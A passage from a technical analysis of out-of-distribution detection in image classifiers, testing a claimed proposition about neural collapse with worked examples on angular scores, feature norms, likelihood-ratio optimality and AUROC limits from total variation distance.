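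|cos θ_c| < (R − ε)/√(C−1) for every class c.

Every ID image then has a higher variance than the outlier. This is Theorem 4.3, and unlike Abrahao's proposition it comes with a proof.

The condition is hard to meet, however. Even with R = 1 and ε = 0, all the outlier's cosines must be below 0.33 in absolute value for ten classes, 0.10 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. The average near outlier in Abrahao's ten-class network, at 0.719, is far above the ten-class limit. No feature that lies wholly in the class subspace can meet the condition, because the average of its squared cosines is always 1/(C−1). Kim and Yoon also show that the distance to the nearest class mean already ranks the outliers covered by the theorem correctly, so the variance isn't needed for them.

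They extend the result to other outliers in a corollary, which uses the identity

variance of the squared distances = 4R²ρ/(C−1),

where ρ is the square of the projection ratio. The variance is thus the same signal that NECO uses, in another form. If ID features lie entirely in the class subspace, ρ is 1 for them, and an outlier can match their variance only by lying entirely in the subspace too. This holds even for an outlier very close to a class mean. Kim and Yoon treat the assumption as an idealised limit, but they found a higher average ρ for ID images than for outliers in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes.

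A shortened class mean lies entirely in the subspace, so its variance equals that of an ID feature. The corollary and the best argument for Abrahao's proposition therefore give the same result for that outlier. For other outliers, their assumptions differ, since Abrahao's proposition requires near outliers to share the directions of ID images, while the corollary gives a separation whenever part of the outlier's feature lies in the null space.

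### Near outliers in ordinary classifiers

Kim and Yoon also report results that bear on how much angles reveal about near outliers. The most direct result involves NCI, Liu and Qin's detector, which combines alignment with norm. When Kim and Yoon tuned the coefficient of the norm term for their CIFAR classifiers, the best value was zero, which left a score based only on angles, apart from differences in length between the weight vectors.

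The tuning used validation images from Tiny ImageNet, a near-outlier set. If near outliers could be detected by length but not by angle, as in the example of the shortened class mean, giving the norm some weight should have helped.

For ImageNet, the closest equivalent is the Euclidean distance from a unit-length feature to the nearest class mean. The next table compares these angular scores with MahaVar and Mahalanobis++, which is Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR@95, in per cent. The CIFAR rows use a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet rows average the results from a ResNet-50 and two transformers.

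| Training set | Near outliers | Angular score | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.20 / 56.92 | 87.73 / 57.30 | 87.73 / 54.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.10 / 51.65 | 89.64 / 52.38 | 90.61 / 45.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.25 / 81.16 | 76.97 / 82.07 | 76.42 / 82.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.78 / 72.05 | 82.81 / 74.64 | 83.48 / 71.56 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | 71.40 / 79.83 | 71.50 / 78.45 | 73.02 / 75.87 |
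| ImageNet | NINCO | 84.79 / 64.69 | 85.56 / 61.95 | 86.92 / 59.03 |

The angular scores are well above chance on every near-outlier set, but they still miss many near outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the CIFAR-10 classifier lets through more than half of them, and the CIFAR-100 classifier about 70 to 80%. Abrahao's explanation may well be right for many of these missed images, but a score at chance would let through 95% of the near outliers.

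The two Mahalanobis columns are weaker evidence about the proposition because, even on unit-length features, Mahalanobis distance also depends on the feature's direction within the null space. The Euclidean scores for ImageNet also differ slightly from the theory, because Kim and Yoon don't subtract μ_G. Subtracting it made their ResNet-50 results much worse.

The variance term helps less with near outliers than the theory might suggest. On the CIFAR classifiers, it raises the AUROC for Tiny ImageNet but not for the other near-outlier set, and Kim and Yoon tuned the term's weight on Tiny ImageNet validation images. The ImageNet gains of about 1.4 points are more convincing because they tuned the weight there on OpenImage-O, a far-outlier set. On ImageNet, the variance alone had an AUROC of only about 58% on each near-outlier set. Most of the useful angular information seems to be in the largest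 cosine.

Abrahao's experiments include a score labelled "cos", which is presumably the largest cosine, though the paper doesn't define it. Its AUROC on near outliers was 89 to 90% for CIFAR-10 and about 78% for CIFAR-100. The networks were trained with an extra loss that alters feature lengths, so they aren't ordinary classifiers, but the figures are close to those for NCI.

These results don't refute a claim about the limit of full collapse, because neither paper reports how close its classifiers were to that limit. A better test would follow an angular score as training continues and the classes tighten. Abrahao trained ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers for 100 to 400 epochs, but tracked maximum softmax probability, energy and KNN on unnormalised features, all of which can also respond to length. The AUROCs of these scores on near outliers rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points. If the angles were losing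 information over that period, gains from length must have more than made up for it.

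## Why might a feature-norm score miss far outliers?

Part (b) of Abrahao's Proposition 5 concerns length instead of angle. It covers every score g(‖h‖), where g can be any function, and states that

AUROC on far outliers ≤ 1/2 + ε_B, with ε_B → 0 as p/C → ∞,

where p is the number of feature dimensions and C the number of classes. When p is much larger than C, most directions belong to the null space. Abrahao writes that far outliers in the null space "concentrate at the ID feature norm by sub-Gaussian concentration". Such an outlier's feature would be just as long as that of an ID image. As with part (a), the paper contains no proof.

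The premise that far outliers lie in the null space is doubtful for the ordinary ResNet-18 that Abrahao measured, where only about a tenth of a far outlier's squared length lay outside the ID subspace. But even if every far outlier did lie in the null space, the argument would still have a separate problem.

### What concentration does and doesn't imply

Vectors with many random entries generally have norms that concentrate around a typical value. Suppose a vector has p entries, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Its squared norm is the sum of p squares, in which large and small values tend to balance out. Each square has mean s² and variance 2s⁴, so the sum has mean ps² and variance 2ps⁴, and its standard deviation is √(2/p) times its mean. Taking the square root halves small relative deviations, so the norm's standard deviation is about 1/√(2p)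 of its typical value, s√p. With p = 2,048, that is 1/64, or 1.6%.

Sub-Gaussian entries, whose extreme values are no more common than those of some Gaussian, behave in much the same way.

Concentration makes the length of such features predictable, but the typical length s√p can still differ between outliers and ID images because s can differ. The next table shows what happens when outlier features are typically 5% shorter.

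| Dimensions p | Variation in length | AUROC of the feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.5% | 0.61 |
| 128 | 6.3% | 0.72 |
| 512 | 3.1% | 0.88 |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 0.99 |

For the last row, if the typical ID length is 1, the standard deviations are 0.0156 for ID images and 0.0148 for outliers. The difference between a random ID length and a random outlier length has mean 0.05 and standard deviation √(0.0156² + 0.0148²) = 0.0216. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(0.05/0.0216) = Φ(2.32) = 0.99, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

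Adding dimensions makes a fixed relative difference in length easier to detect, so concentration can support Abrahao's bound only if something else makes the typical lengths of the two groups equal.

### Testing Abrahao's numerical example

Abrahao's example for part (a) also applies to part (b). With 100 classes, 2,048 dimensions and R/σ = 5, where R is the length of a centred class mean, ε_B is supposed to be below 0.02, so the feature norm would have an AUROC of at most 0.52 on far outliers. The meaning of σ² is ambiguous in the paper, so both readings need checking.

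Suppose first that σ² is the variance along each dimension. An ID feature is then a class mean of length 5σ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in all 2,048 dimensions. In the unconstrained features model μ_G is zero, so lengths can be taken from the origin. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, derive the mean and variance of a Gaussian feature's squared length. With equal noise in every dimension, their formulas reduce to

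mean of ‖h‖² = ‖m‖² + pσ²,
variance of ‖h‖² = 2pσ⁴ + 4‖m‖²σ²,

where m is the mean feature.

Abrahao doesn't specify how outliers are distributed. The simplest assumption is that their features have the same noise as ID features but no class mean. The noise could fill all 2,048 dimensions or only the null space, which has 1,949 dimensions because the class means span 99. The figures below are in units where σ = 1.

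| Group | Mean of ‖h‖² | Variance of ‖h‖² |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | 25 + 2,048 = 2,073 | 4,096 + 100 = 4,196 |
| Outliers with noise in all dimensions | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Outliers with noise in the null space only | 1,949 | 3,898 |

Ranking by squared length is the same as ranking by length, so the AUROC follows from these figures if one treats the squared lengths as normally distributed:

- Noise in all dimensions: Φ((2,073 − 2,048)/√(4,196 + 4,096)) = Φ(25/91.1) = Φ(0.27) = 0.61.
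- Noise in the null space only: Φ((2,073 − 1,949)/√(4,196 + 3,898)) = Φ(124/90.0) = Φ(1.38) = 0.92.

Both are above the supposed maximum of 0.52. The null-space outliers, the kind Abrahao describes, are much easier to detect because they lack the noise that in-distribution features have in the other 99 dimensions.

On this reading, the classes have also barely collapsed, since the cosine between a typical ID feature and its class mean is only about 5/√2,073 = 0.11.

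If p grows while C and R/σ stay fixed, the AUROC falls towards 0.5. The gap in mean squared length stays at 25 for the first kind of outlier and 124 for the second, while the standard deviation of the difference grows roughly as 2√p. But the AUROC only drops to 0.52 at about 62,000 dimensions for the first kind and about 1.5 million for the second. It falls because noise in the added dimensions hides the class means, which is the opposite of collapse.

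Growth in p/C is also not enough to make the score miss null-space outliers. With 10,000 classes and a million dimensions, p/C is 100, compared with about 20 in Abrahao's example. The gap for these outliers is 9,999 + 25 = 10,024, about five times the standard deviation of 2,000, so the AUROC is practically 1. For the score to miss them, p would have to grow faster than C².

Now suppose σ² is the total variance within a class, so each dimension has variance σ²/2,048. The mean squared length of an ID feature is 25 + 1 = 26, and its typical length is 5.10. Its cosine with the class mean is about 5/5.10 = 0.98, which does look like collapse. The variance of the squared length is (2 + 100)/2,048 = 0.050, so its standard deviation is 0.223, or 0.86% of the mean. The standard deviation of the length itself is therefore only about 0.43% of its mean.

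An outlier with the same null-space noise but no class mean has a length of about 0.98, less than a fifth of the ID length, so the feature norm would detect it almost perfectly. Its length would have to be about 5.10 to satisfy the bound, but nothing in the stated model makes it that long, because the model contains no outliers.

The bound holds for every g only if the two groups have nearly the same distribution of lengths, not just the same typical length. Suppose we scale up the null-space noise until the outliers also have a typical length of 5.10. Their lengths then vary by 1/√(2 × 1,949) = 1.60%, nearly four times as much as those of ID images. A detector can therefore score an image as more familiar the closer its length is to 5.10. This score has an AUROC of (2/π) arctan(1.60/0.43) = 0.83, and the proposition covers it because it depends only on the norm.

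### Why ID features might be longer

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect longer features for ID images. It measures length with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a feature's entries. After a ReLU, this is the sum of the entries.

They then construct what they call a hidden classifier by replacing each class weight with its sign, +1 or −1. The hidden logit of a class is the sum of the feature entries with a positive weight minus the sum of those with a negative weight. This logit can't exceed the feature's L1 norm, and equals it when every nonzero entry has a positive weight for that class. Training moves ID features towards this pattern, so their L1 norm approaches the largest hidden logit. If classifiers are less confident about outliers, as earlier theory shows under certain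 conditions, outliers should have smaller norms.

An example with four neurons and two classes shows that the last step needs an assumption about the outliers. The weights are (1, 1, −1, −1) for class 1 and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for class 2.

| Feature | Entries | Logits | L1 norm | Ordinary norm ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image of class 1 | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 10, −10 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Outlier | (5, 0, 5, 0) | 0, 0 | 10 | 7.07 |

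Suppose an outlier activates two neurons, each supporting a different one of two classes. Their contributions to the logits cancel, so the classifier has no confidence in either class. Both activations still add to the feature norm, which can therefore be the same as an in-distribution (ID) image's. Park and colleagues' argument rules this out only if the outlier's active neurons also agree in sign with the weights of a single class, and training doesn't enforce that for outliers.

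This outlier also lies entirely in the null space, because both logits are zero. It is the kind of far outlier Abrahao has in mind, so such outliers are possible. But changing its two entries from 5 to 4 would reduce its norm by 20% and still leave it in the null space.

Liu and Qin hypothesize that ID features need length to spread out into an ETF, and they present this as an alternative to Park and colleagues' explanation. *BootOOD* adds that collapse makes the norms of ID features highly consistent across classes. That should help a norm detector, since unusual lengths are easier to notice when ID lengths fall in a narrow range.

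An older observation also suggests that concentration can help detection. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that the features of outliers gathered around one point, and used the distance from that point as a score. If that point is the origin, the score is the feature norm.

### How well feature norms detect outliers

Park and colleagues tested the plain L1 norm on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with five outlier sets: CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places, and cleaned-up versions of ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN. The average AUROC was 92.40%. They don't report the plain norm's result for each set, but the average puts a lower limit on its performance on the far outliers, SVHN and Places. The five AUROCs add up to 462 points, so even if the norm ranked the other three sets perfectly, these two must have contributed at least 162 points, an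 average of 81%. That is far above chance. However, the FPR@95 over all five sets was 43.00%, which is high for practical use.

The averages in Abrahao's ResNet-18 support the same conclusion. Measured from μ_G, the feature vectors of far outliers were on average 24% shorter than those of ID images. If the lengths in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the ID average, over six times what a 512-dimensional Gaussian would give, the AUROC would still be about 0.80.

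However, the ID images in that comparison were training images, whose norms can be misleading. Park and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The norm separated outliers from the training images but not from new ID images. With real labels, it separated outliers from both. Some of the norm gap between training images and outliers can therefore come from memorisation.

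On ImageNet, the plain L1 norm did about as well as random scores. With a ResNet-50 and outliers from iNaturalist, Places, Textures and the scene collection SUN, its average AUROC was 57.99% and its FPR@95 was 95.22%. These outliers are mostly far, so the result looks rather like what Abrahao predicted. But Park and colleagues trained this network with a contrastive loss, which compares vectors scaled to unit length and so may do little to make the network produce long ID features. They also didn't measure whether the outliers lay in the null space.

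"Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection" attributes the misses to the plain norm ignoring inactive neurons. Because ID images tend to activate fewer neurons, the paper divides the L1 norm by the number of active neurons and calls the result the negative-aware norm (NAN). This raised the average AUROC on ImageNet to 92.32%. Two features with the same norm can have different numbers of active neurons, so NAN isn't a function of the norm and the proposition doesn't cover it. The improvement suggests that the network's features contain information about the outliers that is lost when only the norm is used.

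NAN did worst on Textures, with an AUROC of 88.09%, while a distance-based score reached 96.96%. Park and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on far outliers, which can strongly activate the neurons of a known class. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) similarly notes that even unrecognisable images can activate a network's filters. Its detector measures the norm in the network block that best separates ID images from artificial outliers made from them. The failure Park and colleagues describe differs from the one Abrahao describes, because a feature that strongly activates the neurons of one class has a large component in the class subspace.

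### When length misleads

Later measurements contradict the idea that outliers generally have shorter features. Müller and Hein looked at a range of ImageNet models, with and without pretraining on larger datasets. Natural outliers from NINCO often had longer features than ID images, whereas noise images tended to have shorter ones. They conclude that norm-based detectors may need special training to work.

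This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from Abrahao's claim. NINCO is a near-outlier set, while noise is about as far from a photograph as an image can be. In these models, scoring longer features as more familiar would tend to detect the noise but rank many NINCO images above ID images. But noise is an unusually simple kind of far outlier, so the result doesn't show how well the norm would detect natural ones.

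Müller and Hein also found that feature lengths in SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, varied far more than those of features simulated from the fitted Gaussians. This was true both of the average lengths of different classes and of the lengths within each class. The figures of 1.6% and 3.1% above are therefore too low for such models, and a 5% difference in typical length could be of little use.

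Variation in feature length can make Mahalanobis distance miss outliers. When Müller and Hein halved the length of the NINCO features in SwinV2-B, the detector accepted all of these out-of-distribution images as ID, but it caught them all when the length was doubled. With unscaled features, the detector also failed on 10 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones. It failed on none after they scaled every feature vector to unit length.

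*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports a similar result for a detector that estimates how common a feature is among ID features. Discarding each feature's length substantially improved the detection of far outliers. According to the paper, a perfect picture of a cat can look like an outlier just because its feature is unusually long.

These results are a good reason not to use raw feature lengths in a distance or density score, but length may still help detect far outliers. The synthetic images that Mahalanobis distance failed to flag often had short features, so a score that flags short features might well have caught them.

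The global mean μ_G can also make the norm less informative. Abrahao states the proposition for ‖h‖, without subtracting μ_G, and μ_G is long in networks that end in a ReLU. Suppose that, measured from μ_G, ID features have length 5 and outliers have length 4, and that μ_G has length 10 and is perpendicular to both. Measured from the origin, the lengths become √125 = 11.18 and √116 = 10.77, so the gap shrinks from 20% to under 4%. If the features also vary along μ_G with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC falls from nearly 1 to about 0.74. Subtracting μ_G before taking the norm would avoid this.

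### Networks that give every feature a similar length

In some networks, the final layers remove differences in length between feature vectors. Vision transformers usually apply LayerNorm just before the final linear layer, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. The result always has length √p, where p is the number of entries. If the network stopped there, the feature norm would be the same for every image, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 on any set of outliers.

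But LayerNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, which can make the lengths differ again. For example, the vectors (√2, 0, −√2, 0) and (0, √2, 0, −√2) both have length 2. If the learned scales are 2, 1, 1 and 1 and the shifts are zero, the first vector's length increases to 3.16 while the second's stays at 2. How similar the lengths are therefore depends on the learned scales and shifts.

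Abrahao writes that vision transformer features have approximately constant norm because of LayerNorm. Müller and Hein measured feature norms in four models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, and only one fits this claim. Norms varied little in that model, which was trained with a recipe called augreg, but varied strongly in the other three, both within and between classes. One of those three started from the same pretrained network as the augreg model and differed only in its final training on ImageNet, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how much feature norms vary.

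Where LayerNorm makes feature vectors nearly equal in length, a feature-norm score will detect far outliers poorly, as Abrahao's bound implies. But it will detect near outliers just as poorly, and the failure doesn't depend on neural collapse or the size of the null space.

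## Do these two failures rule out every single score?

If both parts of Abrahao's Proposition 5 are true, no score computed from the cosines between a feature and the class weights can detect near outliers, and no score computed from the feature's length can detect far ones. Abrahao concludes that "No single standard scorer can simultaneously detect near- and far-OOD under NC geometry", where NC is neural collapse. This follows only if every standard score belongs to one of these two families, but most belong to neither.

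### Which scores the proposition covers

Since normalised-logit scores ignore a feature's length and feature-norm scores ignore its direction, any score that responds to both falls outside the proposition.

| Score | Responds to length? | Responds to direction? | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine with the class weights | no | yes | part (a) |
| Feature norm | yes | no | part (b) |
| Maximum logit | yes | yes | neither |
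| Energy | yes | yes | neither |
| Maximum softmax probability | yes | yes | neither |
| KNN on unnormalised features | yes | yes | neither |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | yes | neither |
| KNN on unit-length features | no | yes | part (a), but only under exact collapse |

The last row is borderline because its score also uses the feature's direction within the null space. But under exact collapse with μ_G = 0, all the training features of a class sit at one point, so the distance to the nearest training feature is √(2 − 2 max_c cos θ_c), which depends only on the cosines.

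Abrahao treats seven scores as standard in the experiments. Three are maximum softmax probability, energy and KNN on unnormalised features. The other four, ODIN, ReAct, ASH and Scale, adjust the input, the features or the logits before computing a score from the logits. All seven depend on both length and direction, so the proposition covers none of them. Abrahao writes that logit-based scores "depend on magnitude and direction of logits", which excludes them from part (a).

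Both bounds can hold even when the conclusion is false. For example, suppose a fully collapsed classifier has three classes, no biases and weight vectors of length 1, and each ID feature has length 5 and points along its class weight. If near outliers are the same features shortened to length 4, their cosines are unchanged, so no function of the cosines can separate them from ID images. If far outliers lie in the null space and also have length 5, no function of the norm can detect them.

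| Score | ID image | Near outlier | Far outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature norm | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Energy (negated) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.10 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.333 |
| Distance to nearest training feature | 0 | 1 | 7.07 |

Each of the last four scores has an AUROC of 1 on both kinds of outlier.

The distance of 7.07 is √2 times the ID length, the same distance Abrahao derives in Theorem 4. KNN works as long as outliers are farther from the training features than new ID images are. Abrahao treats the distance as a problem for KNN because an outlier in the null space is equally far from every class, but accepts that whether KNN fails also depends on how tightly the ID features cluster.

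### An example with two noisy signals

Real ID features vary, so no score will separate the groups perfectly. Let *a* measure how much worse an image's alignment with its nearest class is than usual, and let *r* measure how much shorter its feature is than usual. Both are in standard deviations of the ID images, and a higher value now means a less familiar image. Suppose *a* and *r* are independent standard normal variables for ID images. Suppose also that *r* is shifted up by 2 for near outliers and *a* is shifted up by 2 for far outliers, with nothing else changed. Then *a* carries no information about near outliers and *r* carries none about far outliers, as the proposition requires.

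The table gives AUROC and the share of outliers detected when the threshold flags 5% of ID images. FPR@95 is 100% minus that share.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near detected | Far detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| r | 0.92 | 0.50 | 64% | 5% |
| a + r | 0.84 | 0.84 | 41% | 41% |
| max(a, r) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 53% | 53% |

The score a has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 on far outliers, by the same calculation as for feature lengths. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID images and flags a far outlier with probability Φ(2 − 1.645) = 0.64.

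The sum does worse than the matching specialist because it adds the noise of both signals but the shift of only one. Its standard deviation is √2, which raises the threshold to 2.33. An outlier's sum has mean 2 and exceeds the threshold with probability Φ((2 − 2.33)/√2) = 0.41. The AUROC is Φ(2/2) = 0.84.

With the maximum, an ID image causes a false alarm if either signal exceeds the threshold, so the threshold has to be 1.95, where each signal alone would flag about 2.5% of ID images. The detector misses an outlier only if both signals stay below 1.95. The probability of staying below is 0.975 for the unshifted signal and 0.482 for the shifted one, so the detector misses 0.975 × 0.482 = 47% of outliers and catches 53%.

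Both a + r and max(a, r) are single scores in the ordinary sense, since a detector computes one number and compares it with one threshold. Both perform well above chance on each kind of outlier, even though a and r are each useless against one kind when used alone.

The maximum logit also combines a length signal and an angle signal. With weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, its logarithm is log ‖h‖ + log cos θ, where θ is the angle to the predicted class. But the weight on each signal depends on how much length and cosine vary in the network, and these weights may suit the outliers badly. If length varies by 10% among ID images and the cosine by 2%, the maximum logit ranks images roughly by 5r + a. In the example, that score has an AUROC of 0.92 on near outliers but only 0.61 on far ones. So a score can fall outside both of Abrahao's families and still detect far outliers poorly.

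### The best score against a known kind of outlier

We can use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem in statistics, to work out how much better than the maximum a better-designed score could do. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) includes a figure much like the example above, with one cluster of points for the hypothesis under test and one for each of two alternatives. The figure marks several regions in which a test could reject the hypothesis, including everything to one side of a line and a circle around one of the alternatives. If the regions contain equal shares of the first cluster, they produce the same number of false alarms, and the choice between them depends on how many cases of each alternative they miss.

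Suppose ID images have density p_ID and outliers have a known density p_out. The lemma states that, among all detectors with a given rate of false alarms, the one that catches the most outliers flags an input x when the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_ID(x) exceeds some constant k. Mikusheva (2011), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, compares this to spending a budget. The budget is the allowed rate of false alarms, and the detector should spend it on the inputs that yield the most outliers for each false alarm.

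The proof is short. Let T(x) be 1 where the likelihood-ratio detector flags x and 0 elsewhere, and let S(x) be the same for any other detector with no more false alarms. Then

(T(x) − S(x)) (p_out(x) − k p_ID(x)) ≥ 0 for every x,

because T is 1 wherever the second bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Integrating over x gives

(outliers caught by T) − (outliers caught by S) ≥ k × (false alarms of T − false alarms of S) ≥ 0.

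Mikusheva also proves that any equally good detector must agree with T except where the ratio equals exactly k. The likelihood ratio catches the most outliers at every false-alarm rate, so it also has the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) extend this point to FPR@95 in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

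In the two-signal example, the likelihood ratio is exp(2r − 2) for near outliers and exp(2a − 2) for far ones. The first increases with r and the second with a, so at 5% false alarms the best detector of near outliers flags r > 1.645 and the best detector of far outliers flags a > 1.645. These are different regions, so no detector is best against both. This conflict arises whenever the two likelihood ratios rank inputs differently, with or without neural collapse.

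The sum a + r is also optimal, but for a third kind of outlier, which shifts both signals by the same amount d. The likelihood ratio is then exp(d(a + r) − d²), which increases with a + r. When each signal shifts by 1.41, for the same total distance of 2, the sum detects 64% of these outliers and the maximum detects only 50%.

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine p-values. Adding the two deviations a and r is Stouffer's method, and taking the larger one is equivalent to Tippett's, which uses the smallest p-value. According to *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017), any combination that is monotonic in the p-values is optimal against some alternative. Reviews have therefore recommended different methods. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) records one that favoured Stouffer's method and another that preferred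 Fisher's, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, when nothing is known about the alternative.

### When one score is best for both kinds

A uniformly most powerful test detects every alternative under consideration at least as often as any other test with the same false alarm rate. CUNY's course notes *Hypothesis Testing* call such tests rare. But such a test does exist when all the likelihood ratios increase with the same quantity.

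Suppose that near outliers shift r by 1, far outliers shift r by 3, and neither changes a. The likelihood ratios are then exp(r − 0.5) and exp(3r − 4.5). Both increase with r, so r is the best score for both kinds of outlier. Even so, at a 5% false alarm rate it detects 91% of the far outliers but only 26% of the near ones.

The same holds if near and far outliers shift a and r in the same proportions but one kind shifts them further. If the two shifts differ in direction, the detection performance lost by using one score depends on the angle between them. That angle is 90° in the two-signal example, but it may be much smaller in practice. In the ordinary ResNet-18 that Abrahao measured, near outliers fell below the ID averages by 0.164 in relative norm and 0.239 in cosine, and far outliers by 0.239 and 0.259. If length and cosine vary independently among ID images, these two shifts are within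 about 8° of each other, whatever the standard deviations of the two signals. A weighted sum in the direction halfway between them would lose almost no performance on either kind. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over outliers and compares them with training images. Correlation between the signals could also make the angle larger.

Paplhám and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the conflict is often mild. They ranked fourteen methods of estimating a model's uncertainty by how well each detected near outliers, then by how well each detected far ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.74 for models that estimate a person's age from a photograph. The methods differ in both how they train the network and how they compute the score, so some of the agreement may come from better networks rather than better scores.

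The conflict can also be worse than 90°. Mikusheva's example of a problem without a uniformly most powerful test is a normal mean that may be above or below its usual value. Feature length can behave like this, since Müller and Hein found that natural outliers often had longer features than ID images, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. A detector that flags short features catches 64% of outliers whose length is two standard deviations too small, but only about one in 7,500 of those whose length is two standard deviations too large. Flagging any unusual length catches 52% of each, with an AUROC of 0.86. That score uses only the norm, so a single family can sometimes cover two opposite kinds of outlier.

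### Weighing near outliers against far ones

If a detector will face both kinds, one can treat them as a single population in which a share w of the outliers are near. Its density is the weighted average of the two densities. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses an average of this kind when the outliers in a sample come from several distributions. In the two-signal example, the likelihood ratio becomes

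w exp(2r − 2) + (1 − w) exp(2a − 2).

With w = 0.5, the detector ranks images by exp(2a) + exp(2r), a smooth version of max(a, r). At a 5% false alarm rate, it detects about 53% of each kind, a fraction of a percentage point more than max(a, r) does.

No score based on a and r can do better than this on both kinds at once. A detector's detection rate on the equal mixture is the average of its rates on the two kinds, and the lemma shows that this average is at most about 53%. A detector can therefore exceed 53% on one kind only by falling below it on the other. Covering both kinds equally means detecting 11 percentage points less of each kind than its specialist does. The maximum can close this gap by allowing more false alarms, since it detects 64% of each kind if it may flag about 9% of ID images.

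The best ranking changes with w. The likelihood ratio built for 90% near outliers detects about 63% of near outliers but only 27% of far ones. It catches more outliers in total than the equal-weight version if that share is right, but does much worse if most outliers are far. This problem disappears when a uniformly most powerful test exists, because any weighted average of likelihood ratios that increase with r also increases with r.

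Someone who thinks missing a near outlier is more harmful than missing a far one can give near outliers more weight, even if they are no more common. Neyman and Pearson discuss a similar trade-off between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They leave the balance to the investigator because mathematics can only show how to control the risks.

In practice p_out is unknown, so a detector needs a substitute for it. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses features from an auxiliary set of outliers. According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors estimate only the ID density, which amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the feature space. In the two-signal example, that assumption leads to the score a² + r², the squared distance from the centre of the ID images. This score detects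 about 42% of each kind of outlier, compared with 53% for the maximum, partly because it also flags features that are unusually long or unusually well aligned.

### Which reading is impossible

No single score can be the best available for both near and far outliers when the two likelihood ratios order inputs differently. The lemma proves this for fixed distributions of ID images, near outliers and far outliers, without any assumption about collapse. But the result is weak, because the best compromise score may detect each kind of outlier almost as well as a score specialized for that kind.

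Whether one score can work for both near and far outliers at a single threshold depends on how much error is acceptable. In the two-signal example with 5% false alarms, one score can detect half of each kind. No score based on a and r can detect 60% of each, although r alone detects more than 60% of near outliers and a alone detects more than 60% of far ones.

In the example, a single score can beat chance on both near and far outliers, and Proposition 5 gives no general reason why this should be impossible. It would be impossible if the ID distribution were a mixture of the near and far distributions. The average of a score's two AUROCs, weighted by the mixture proportions, would then be exactly 0.5, so the score could beat chance on one kind only by doing worse than chance on the other. For features that vary continuously, this is the only case in which no score beats chance on both. Neither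 of Abrahao's bounds implies that the ID distribution is such a mixture, because each limits only the information in one signal about one kind of outlier, not the information in the whole feature.

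## What limits apply to every score, whatever its form?

The limits in Proposition 5 apply to detectors that use angle alone or length alone, so a score that uses both can avoid them. But no score can use information that the features lack. If the network gives outliers nearly the same features as ID images, a detector that uses only those features will confuse the two groups, however it combines angle and length.

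### A ceiling on AUROC

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set,

d = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P be the distribution of ID features and Q the distribution of outlier features. d is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

For any score and any threshold, let A be the set of features that the detector accepts. The share t of ID images it accepts can exceed the share f of outliers it accepts by at most d. The ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold moves, so every point on it satisfies t ≤ f + d, and t can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under this curve, which gives

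AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(1, f + d) df = 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = 1/2 + d − d²/2.

The subtracted term is the area of a triangle that lies above the line t = f + d and has two shorter sides of length 1 − d. If d = 0.2, the area is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, so no score computed from these features can have an AUROC above 0.68.

A simple case reaches this ceiling. Suppose that 20% of ID images have features that no outlier has, 20% of outliers have features that no ID image has, and the remaining 80% of each group share the same distribution. The best score ranks the distinctive ID images highest and the distinctive outliers lowest. When both images in a pair come from the shared distribution, which happens with probability 0.64, the score does no better than chance, so it ranks half of those pairs incorrectly.

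The same inequality limits FPR@95. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images must accept at least 95% − d of the outliers. The limit is the same under the later OpenOOD convention, which treats outliers as the positive class.

| d | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
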